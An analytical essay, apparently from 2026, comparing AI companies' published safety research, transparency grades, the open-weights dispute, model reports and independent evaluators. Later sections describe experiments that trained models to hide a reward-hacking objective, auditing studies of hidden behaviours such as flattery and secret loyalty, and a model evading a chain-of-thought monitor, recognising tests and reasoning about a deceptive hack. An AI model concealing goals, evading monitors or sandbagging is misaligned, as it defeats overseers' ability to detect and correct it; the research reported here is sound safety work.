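Ranked by percentage, Google DeepMind drops from first to last. The percentages are only approximate shares, because the larger numbers cover a longer period (January 2020 to March 2025) and give a company only partial credit for a paper it wrote with others. They are still good enough to show that Anthropic's share is higher than Google DeepMind's, since Anthropic's percentage is more than ten times as large.

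Meta's second place is much less certain. Strauss and colleagues collected papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, and they warn that this probably makes the companies' research look less influential than it is. If Meta published more than about 200 generative AI papers in those years, it falls behind Google DeepMind. It seems likely that Meta published that many, since the same study counted 369 from Microsoft.

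The figure for Google DeepMind is also too low, because the 969 papers include those from the rest of Google. The narrow definition of safety lowers it further. Under the broader definition, 16% of all papers from the five companies were about safety and reliability, and Google wrote almost two-thirds of the five companies' total.

Safety papers can also make up a high share of a company's publications because the company withholds other research. Anthropic generally withholds capability research, so safety papers are a larger share of what it publishes. Google DeepMind could raise its share by publishing less about how it builds models, even if it published no more safety papers.

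Ranking the companies by citations changes the order again. The study's totals for each company cover all generative AI research, so they measure the company's influence on the field more than its contribution to safety.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Anthropic (46) | Google DeepMind (40) | Meta (9) |
| Safety papers, 2023 and 2024 | Google DeepMind (24) | Anthropic (18) | Meta (5) |
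| Rough share of generative AI papers | Anthropic (29%) | Meta (8%) | Google DeepMind (2.5%) |
| Citations, all generative AI papers | Google DeepMind (69,453) | Meta (12,584) | Anthropic (8,127) |
| Citations per generative AI paper | Meta (196) | Anthropic (131) | Google DeepMind (72) |

Each company comes first on at least one measure, so each could cite one that favors it. Meta's lead in citations per paper is probably the least meaningful result in the table, because the average would fall if the missing papers were mostly rarely cited ones. One paper can also distort a citation total. Strauss and colleagues found that their data lacked the citations for OpenAI's main paper on RLHF, which had about 13,000. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters.

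These figures also don't show how many papers each company publishes per safety researcher, and a small team could be very productive but still come last on a simple count. Comparing the companies this way would require staff numbers based on the same definition of a safety researcher, but each company can decide for itself whether an engineer who builds filters for its chatbot counts as one.

Most people want to know which company publishes the most research on preventing catastrophes, and the total number of papers is the best of these measures for that. By that measure, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish similar amounts, and Meta publishes much less.

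### What the counts leave out

Meta's low total depends partly on what counts as safety. The Future of Life Institute counts only research relevant to extreme risks, which excludes much of the work on present harms that Pineau favoured at FAIR. A definition that covered everything meant to make a product safer would raise Meta's total, because it would include tools such as Llama Guard.

Meta's count of zero for 2023 is surprising even under the narrow definition, because the company released CyberSecEval that December, and its cyberattack tests seem to measure a dangerous capability. The compilers may have dated it to 2024 or considered it too close to ordinary computer security, and either decision would be defensible.

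A definition that left out interpretability would disadvantage Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead. It would remove 19 of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues found. A search can also miss interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues searched a public archive for titles with safety-related words, and the title of a paper on how a model stores facts might not contain any. An error in their code also excluded some papers from the first version of their study, which they later corrected.

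The counts depend just as much on where researchers look. OpenAlex, the public database that Strauss and colleagues used for most of their data, contained no Anthropic papers because Anthropic publishes so much on its own websites. They therefore added research from Anthropic's site, including research blog posts. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, a rule that would exclude informal posts such as Google DeepMind's negative report on sparse autoencoders.

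Papers with academic co-authors cause a different problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for example, had two authors from Google DeepMind, but the first author wasn't one of them. A study could treat it in three ways:

- If any author from the company is enough, Google DeepMind gets credit for a whole paper.
- If the company gets credit in proportion to its authors, as in the study by Strauss and colleagues, it gets a fraction of a paper.
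- If the first author must belong to the company, it gets nothing unless the paper also appears on the company's website.

The last rule disadvantages laboratories like FAIR, where many researchers also held university posts. Companies also get little credit under it for helping outside researchers, which the Future of Life Institute tracks separately. The institute lists Anthropic's fellowships and free use of its models, usually worth $1,000 per researcher, and a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. It found no mentoring or grant programme for outside safety researchers at Meta, although Meta gave outside evaluators early access to versions of Muse Spark.

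Such programmes can also change which subjects get studied. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to work on model organisms, and warned that progress might be slow without money from governments, charities or universities. By 2026 Anthropic was funding and mentoring fellows to work on model organisms, among other subjects, so that forecast now looks too pessimistic.

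A count of publications also doesn't reflect their size. The Future of Life Institute includes code, data and model weights in its list, but almost always counts them as part of the paper that announced them. So Gemma Scope 2 would add no more to Google DeepMind's total than a short paper with one experiment.

The most serious gap is that no search can find suppressed papers. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out unpublished research may be a significant limitation. They tried to allow for it by asking whether each line of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. If a company has strong reasons to study something but publishes little about it, it may have done more research than it has published.

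They also note that the gap probably varies by subject. Companies can publish interpretability research fairly freely, but publishing some research on resisting attacks would show attackers what to try next. The ten papers on robustness may therefore understate the research done on that subject by more than the 19 on interpretability do. Google DeepMind's safety team says most of its work on developing safeguards is unpublished, which partly confirms this.

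Readers can use the companies' incentives to guess where papers are missing, but not how many. Each company could provide that number without publishing anything sensitive, by reporting how many safety papers its reviewers considered in a year and how many they approved, delayed or refused.

### Grades and scores for disclosure

Two indices rate companies on how much they disclose, but neither gives a separate score for publishing safety research. The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and independent experts then gave each company a letter grade in each of six areas. The experts could weigh the evidence within an area however they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

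| Area | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D+ |
| Existential safety, which includes the count of papers | D+ | D | F |

None of the ten indicators behind the "information sharing" grade concerns research papers. Two cover technical documents, namely the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything) and a description of how the model should behave. Anthropic was the only one of the nine companies to publish both, while Google DeepMind and Meta published neither. Google DeepMind still got a much better grade than Meta, so the difference must come from the other indicators, such as signing voluntary agreements, reporting incidents and supporting regulation.

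Some of those indicators measure agreement with the institute's aims more than openness. A company can gain credit for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, or for answering the institute's survey. The institute, which also campaigns on AI risk, chose the indicators, and independent experts assigned the grades.

Companies that publish a lot of safety research still received low grades for existential safety, so a long list of papers is not proof of safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did better than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The experts still found that these three companies had "no explicit safety strategy".

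Meta's overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rose from D to D+ between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C. In July 2025 the institute used its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) to ask Google DeepMind to publish its full whistleblowing policy, the rules that protect staff who report wrongdoing. A year later, Google DeepMind had described the policy in its survey response but still hadn't published it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs.

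The other index is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about a leading model, such as its training data, the computation used to develop it and its effects after release. A company could score well without publishing any safety research.

AI companies' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Part of the drop may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added indicators and assessed some companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored 14. Anthropic, Google and Meta all ranked in the middle.

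Changes in rank are better evidence, because every company in an edition faces the same indicators. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Anthropic and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from fourth and fifth place to the top two. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* reports that Google and Meta submitted their own reports in 2025, but the index team had to prepare Anthropic's. Anthropic's rise therefore didn't come from presenting itself well.

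The overall ranking doesn't show some differences between the companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* names ten companies, including Anthropic and Google but not Meta, that disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models, such as energy and water use. But the same article describes Meta as "quite opaque" overall, even though the index assessed Llama 4, a model anyone can download.

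## Open weights and open safety research are different things

A company can release a model's weights and publish little about how it made the model, as Meta did with Llama 4. People who argue about openness often treat these two decisions as one. In July 2026, a dispute over open weights made Anthropic look like the least open of the leading developers, although Anthropic had published more safety papers than Google DeepMind or Meta.

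### The industry letter

The dispute began with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories for "distillation", or training one model on another's outputs. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable model. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thought this claim was exaggerated, since Fable 5 had come out only shortly before.

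OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, but some researchers were more worried about losing access to them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said being cut off from the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which makes AI chips. The signatories urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", and argued that open weights make AI cheaper to build on, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while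 open ones let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. They conceded that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights. Shepard (2026) noted that they didn't mention China or Moonshot.

Meta's support was unsurprising because Zuckerberg had argued for open models in 2024 and would soon do so again. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the first list of signatories, but Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic still had not.

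The letter's signatories ask the government not to restrict open models, but they don't commit to releasing any themselves. Google signed it and kept Gemini's weights private. The signatories don't commit to publishing safety research either. They come closest to the subject when they ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His argument against a ban runs roughly as follows:

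1. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. It could do this with a model it never released, so it makes no difference whether American businesses use open Chinese models.
2. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems. Open weights may increase this danger, because a developer can't easily monitor downloaded copies and can't take them back. But the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on those businesses wouldn't stop them.
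3. The government should instead keep advanced chips out of China, act against distillation on an industrial scale, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected the claims that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" and that broad access to AI "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". He thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases. In biology, for example, he feared, as Miotti had, that attackers could act much faster than defenders.

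Amodei, not the signatories, used the word "necessarily". The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Neither statement means that openness always helps, or that it helps defenders more than attackers. The two sides are therefore closer than their public quarrel suggested, and differ mainly over who should have to produce evidence. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted tests before release.

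A recent case in computer security supports the signatories. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its systems that July, it first tried a commercial model, whose safeguards blocked the work. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to The Indian Express. Nobody has a similar example from biology, the area that worries Amodei most.

Testing before release would settle only part of this. A test can estimate how much a model helps someone make a weapon, but not which safeguards outsiders will invent once they have the weights, or how many defenders will use the model. Wrongly releasing weights is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding them, because a company can release weights later but can't withdraw them.

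### The charge of self-interest

Critics attributed Anthropic's absence to its business interests. Bill Gurley, an investor at Benchmark, wrote that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to "kneecap open source". Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a good free model takes customers away from it. If the accusation about Kimi K3 is true, Moonshot had also used Anthropic's product to build a rival.

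Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". Readers can't verify his goal, but he opposed the ban in public, which would be odd if he simply wanted protection. Critics have a stronger case against the measures he supports. Restrictions on chips and distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Masnick accuses the company in his headline of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Compulsory testing would apply to Claude as well, but a closed developer might pass more easily because it can point to filters and monitoring that an open developer can't attach to a downloaded copy.

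The Next Web also pointed to an awkward precedent from 12 June, when the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't practically enforce this, so it switched both models off worldwide. It protested that other companies' models already had the capability that worried the government, and defenders of open weights made a similar argument in July. But Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it controlled, which is different from giving away a file that anyone can copy and modify. The Next Web described this distinction as coherent but "extremely convenient".

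The signatories had financial interests too. As Shepard pointed out, wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Because both sides had money at stake, their motives are weak evidence about whether open weights are dangerous.

### Two separate choices

The table below sorts six models or model families by whether the developer released the weights and by how much safety research it has published on them or released for use with them.

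| | Much published safety research | Little published safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Claude: Anthropic publishes long studies of its internal workings. Gemini: Google DeepMind has published work on detecting misuse and on how the model behaves in tests. | Muse Spark: Meta issued a safety report, but little research that other developers could build on. |
| Open weights | Gemma: Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of tools for studying it. Llama: Meta described the safety training of Llama 2 in detail and released tools such as Llama Guard. | Muse Glimmer: anyone can download it, but Meta doesn't appear to have published a substantial study of its safety. |

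Choosing a model's row is easier than choosing its column. A company has either released a model's weights or it hasn't, though Meta's licences restrict some large companies. Whether a company publishes "much" or "little" safety research is a matter of judgement. Someone could reasonably move Gemini to the "little" column, since Google DeepMind's safety team says most of its work on developing safeguards is unpublished.

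Meta appears in three of the four cells, and Google in two. "Meta is open" could be true of Llama, half true of Muse Glimmer and false of the original Muse Spark. Meta has since changed Muse Spark's position by releasing Muse Spark Open, which belongs with Muse Glimmer. Anthropic is in one cell because it has never released a model's weights. Its critics in July were right about that, but Anthropic had published far more about Claude's faults than Meta had about Muse Glimmer's.

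Anyone with a suitable computer can study Muse Glimmer and publish the results, so it could move to the left-hand column without Meta's help.

### What weights add, and what they take away

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "black-box access" as typical of current third-party evaluations. Evaluators with this access send a model questions through an interface and read its answers. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model and examine its internals, which is why outsiders use Anthropic's circuit-tracing tool on open models and not on Claude.

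Open weights also make an experiment easier to repeat, because a downloaded model stays the same, while a company can change or retire a model it hosts. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, any outsider halfway through a study of them would have had to stop. Research on a closed model's internals is even harder for outsiders to repeat, because they never had access to those internals.

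The same permanence can make safety research riskier to publish. Researchers who find a way around Claude's safeguards can wait for Anthropic to fix the flaw before publishing, but a paper on a flaw in an open model may help attackers for as long as anyone runs an unfixed copy.

Outside access to closed models is still useful. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. Outsiders can show through an interface that a product gives dangerous advice, but that access may not be enough to find out why, or whether the model is hiding something.

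### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied that last problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit biases in a reward model, the part of RLHF that predicts people's preferences, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the language model. Anthropic later used methods from the exercise to help audit its commercial models.

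A test with four teams and one model can show that this kind of audit is workable, but it can't measure how much access to the model's internals helps. The strongest evidence four teams could provide would be if two had access, two didn't, and only the two with access succeeded. Even then, if access made no difference and two teams were going to succeed anyway, there would be a one in six chance that they were the two with access. The teams might also differ in skill.

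In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 and released it with its training data so that others could study the problem. They first trained Llama on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, such as favouring answers that recommend films, use unnecessary decimal places or put chocolate in recipes. They then rewarded answers that exploited most of these biases, leaving out five. The model learned to exploit those five as well, which suggests it had acquired a general aim of scoring well with the reward model and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to admit to this behaviour.

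After that, questioning the Llama version revealed almost nothing. Marks and colleagues had drawn some information about the biases from their model with two unusual kinds of prompt. Having the model write the user's next message worked in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour worked in 11.4%. Both almost always failed on the Llama version. That version used simpler training as well as a different model, and outsiders can't examine the original to learn which difference mattered.

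Examining the model's internals was more promising. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on the ordinary Llama model. One of its features became active when the model exploited biases about films, voting or decimal places. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the same feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. They held no contest between teams, and said they were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team in one.

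A much larger experiment was less favourable to interpretability. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end.

| Tools available to the agent | Share of investigations that found the behaviour |
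|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus an attempt to make the model more honest by altering its internal activity | 22.3% |

Tools that examine or alter a model's internals did help with some of the easier cases, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders added little for any type of model. Part of the problem was that the investigator agent ignored or misread accurate evidence from some tools. A human specialist might have made better use of it, so the experiment is stronger evidence about automated audits than about audits in general.

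*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also found that internal access brought limited gains in detecting a model's lies. Most of the benefit came from the last layer before the output, and internal access didn't seem to help with kinds of deception the detector hadn't been trained on.

Auditors may still need weights. The best tool in AuditBench doesn't read the model's internals, but it requires the model to continue raw text outside the usual conversation format, which a company's interface may not allow. The researchers also needed weights to make the 56 models. They released these models, along with further versions built on Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

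Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme worked on both the Llama replication and AuditBench. They could release their test models because Meta and Alibaba had released weights; Anthropic had no open model for them to use. Open weights helped in these two cases, though Amodei may still be right that they don't necessarily help people develop safeguards.

### Making open release safer

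In his July post, Amodei mentioned one line of research that might reduce the danger of open weights. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, had developed it with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to store dangerous knowledge in removable parts of a model.

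1. The developer separates general training text from text on sensitive subjects. The main experiment had four of these: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a less common programming language, which stood in for specialised code.
2. Each layer of the model gets a large core and one small module for each subject.
3. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both help it predict the next word. The module always learns from the text. The core learns from it only some of the time, which in the main experiment was half.
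4. After training, the developer can delete a module, and most of the specialised knowledge goes with it.

For an input h, the output of a layer is

core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h)

where each E is a module and each m is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if not. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from a single training run.

Developers can instead filter the training data so that the model never trains on the sensitive text. That works well, but each version of the model then needs its own training run. Roland and colleagues scored each method by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted the same kind of text equally well. In a small experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on a topic whose module they kept, nearly matching the fully trained ordinary model. On a topic they had removed, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering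 scored 0.65. A model can still partly predict text on a removed topic because general knowledge of language helps with any subject.

GRAM and filtering also performed similarly on the four sensitive subjects, but GRAM needed a fifth as much training to produce five versions of the model. When the researchers deleted half the labels that identify sensitive text, GRAM removed the subjects more thoroughly, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). This is a practical advantage because nobody can label every dangerous page in a huge collection of web text.

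Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before releasing a model's weights. The developer could then sell access to the complete version and give away the reduced one. Deleting the modules should protect an open model better than refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in place.

The evidence for using GRAM this way is still limited. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, while Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. The gap between the complete and reduced versions grew with size, but larger reduced models still did better than smaller ones on the subjects the researchers had removed. The researchers also tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge by retraining the model, but they used only about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. They describe this as a limited adversary, and someone who has downloaded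 a model can use as much text as they can find and afford to train on. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a harder test on filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters, which resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. But those models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example with a search tool.

Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. It warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. The researchers also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

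Even a clean separation would have a drawback, because defenders need some of the same knowledge as attackers. An open model without its cybersecurity module would be safer to release, but it would probably have been much less useful to Hugging Face in July.

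## Safety reports on particular models, and who may write them

A system card covers a single product, and people need it when they start using that product. If it comes out late, customers and governments have to guess whether the developer tested the model at all. Research such as Anthropic's circuit tracing and Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders helps people study many models and may stay useful for years, and a delay in publishing it mainly hurts other researchers. The company selling the model also writes the system card and decides what to leave out, and by 2026 outside evaluators were asking for the right to publish their own findings.

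### The delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google promised safety reports at least twice before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In July 2023 it told the White House it would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The scope was models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. The reports were to cover safety tests, important limitations, effects such as bias, and attempts to make the model misbehave. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google pledged to report its models' capabilities and limitations publicly and to be open about how it assessed their risks.

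Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, noticed that the word "safety" didn't appear in the announcement, and called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, a card followed three weeks later. One expert on AI governance called the six-page card "meager". Google published a longer report in late June.

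Whether Google broke its promise depends partly on what counts as a release. Google called the model a "preview" and said in May that it would publish a more detailed report when it made the final version fully available. But the public could already use the preview, and Google was advertising it as better than its competitors' models. If a preview doesn't count as a release, a company can delay the report indefinitely by continuing to call the model a preview.

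Google had a better defence in the White House pledge, which didn't require a report to come out on the same day as the model. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* mentions this argument but still finds the delay concerning, because for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested for dangerous capabilities. I think both points are right, because a promise without a deadline is hard to break but does little to help someone deciding whether to use the model today.

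In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and say when they tested.

Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and that its models underwent checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". This addressed the signatories' complaint that Google had refused to confirm whether the institute took part, but in the reply Nolan quotes, Google doesn't accept their definition of deployment or their timetable.

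### What changed with Gemini 4

By the autumn of 2026 Google was publishing far more about its leading models. Its report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is the clearest comparison with the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Model introduced | March 2025, as a preview | About 1 October 2026 |
| First safety document | Three weeks later | Dated October 2026 |
| Length | Six pages | A 14-page card and a 217-page safety report |
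| Outside testing | No substantive detail, according to the parliamentarians | Separate sections on independent testing |

Together, the card and report on Argon are nearly 40 times as long as the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also cover subjects closer to alignment research, such as whether the model recognises when it is being tested and whether it deliberately does badly on tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a separate post published on 13 October, explains the company's approach to safety for the model.

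According to thezvi's review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, the extra pages report that the model was much more likely than its predecessors to recognise a test. It could also often get past a monitor reading its chain of thought, though doing so made it worse at hard tasks. That fits the safety team's earlier argument about written reasoning. The review also quotes Argon reasoning that if it carried out a certain hack, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper".

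The review praises the report's length but criticizes its contents. According to the review, Google compared Argon with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on which made Argon look better, and didn't explain some scores well enough for readers to know what they meant. The longer report is still an improvement, because readers can find such faults only in a published report, but the faults show why length is a poor measure of openness.

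Google soon replaced Argon with Neon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts Neon as the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks. This time Google discussed safety at launch. It said Neon kept the same protections against severe misuse as Carbon, the Gemini 4 model it recommends for the hardest projects, and passed 99.2% of an internal test of honesty in AI agents. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the test contained.

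The pace of model releases is a problem for the reports. Argon had a 217-page report and was Google's new model for about seven weeks. A company releasing models this quickly has to decide which changes need a full report and which only a short update, and none of the pledges from 2023 and 2024 settles that.

### The three companies' reports compared

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports ran to hundreds of pages, but conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, took this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete (*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

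One of Anthropic's reports on a single model is its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means a model secretly using its access to undermine the people it works for. Anthropic dated the report 11 February 2026, the month it released the model. It gave an unredacted copy to METR, which published a review. When Anthropic revised the report in March, METR (2026) published a second version of its review, with an appendix explaining how the two versions differed.

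Meta has a weaker record on timing and detail. Nolan found that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta later published a safety report on Muse Spark, but in October 2026 it made Muse Wonder available to customers before publishing the full report it had promised, as Google had done with Gemini 2.5 Pro a year and a half earlier.

| | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
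|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 dated the month of release | Report on Argon dated the month Google introduced it | Full report on Muse Wonder still to come at launch |
| Outsiders' part | METR reviewed an unredacted report and published its own opinion | Google describes independent testing in its own report | Evaluators had early access to Muse Spark |
| Alignment | A whole report on sabotage | Sections on recognising tests and deliberately doing badly | No threshold for deceptive models in its *Frontier AI Framework* |

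The second row matters most for readers, because a company that summarises an outsider's test in its own report can choose which findings to mention and how to word them. If the outsider also publishes separately, readers can see where the two accounts disagree.

### Risk Reports and roadmaps

Anthropic made this kind of outside review a regular practice in 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February, introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. A Roadmap sets out the safety work the company plans to do, so readers can later check whether the company did it. A Risk Report assesses the dangers from Anthropic's models and the measures against them. It can cover dangers that don't start with a model's release, such as AI automating AI research inside the company.

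Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who criticised Anthropic that autumn, wrote that the same version also abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic now tells the public more about the dangers of its models, which is a gain for openness, but a Risk Report that described a serious danger would no longer come with the old promise to stop.

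METR had tried out its role in a pilot in October 2025. Anthropic gave it an unredacted draft of an internal review, sample data from alignment tests on Claude 4 models, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 hadn't crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy (METR, 2025). METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR's conclusion would most depend on. METR couldn't publish the answers, so readers had to trust it about what they contained.

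For the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also assessed how much Anthropic had redacted and whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly. This is a sensible way to handle secrets, because readers who can't see a deleted passage can at least learn whether someone who has seen it thinks the deletion was fair.

METR later questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have seen that conclusion but not METR's criticism.

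### "Without editorial control"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised that Anthropic would go further and host a team of embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence" a few days later.

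Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. But these supervisors answer to the government and have legal powers. Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and could stop inviting them, so what the evaluators may publish depends on an agreement with the company they are judging.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators should have full editorial control and should tell the public about their methods, their findings and how much access they had. It also says AI companies shouldn't own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes that evaluators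 try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. It concentrates on models that secretly work against their developers.

In mid-October, however, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. It cited two people familiar with the talks. Both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

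The companies were also considering whether to have employees watch the evaluators, and whether to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would make leaks less likely. But staff may say less about a safety problem if a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't compare it with others.

The worry about trade secrets is at least partly legitimate. If an evaluator finds that a particular training method taught a model to hide its reasoning, they have to describe the method to explain the danger properly, and the method may be what a competitor wants to know. A person with experience of such disputes told Reuters that commercially important information often overlaps with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

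Anthropic replied that the report "did not accurately characterize all of its discussions". It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms.

That reply is a large concession, because a right to approve a report is editorial control, whatever the reason for it. Anthropic could reasonably say that Amodei's promise concerned fully embedded evaluators and that new firms are still earning that status. But most readers wouldn't have understood a promise that evaluators could publish without editorial control that way.

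### The arrangement since October

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced new terms under which evaluators would see much of the safety information that the company keeps private, and would publish their evidence and conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
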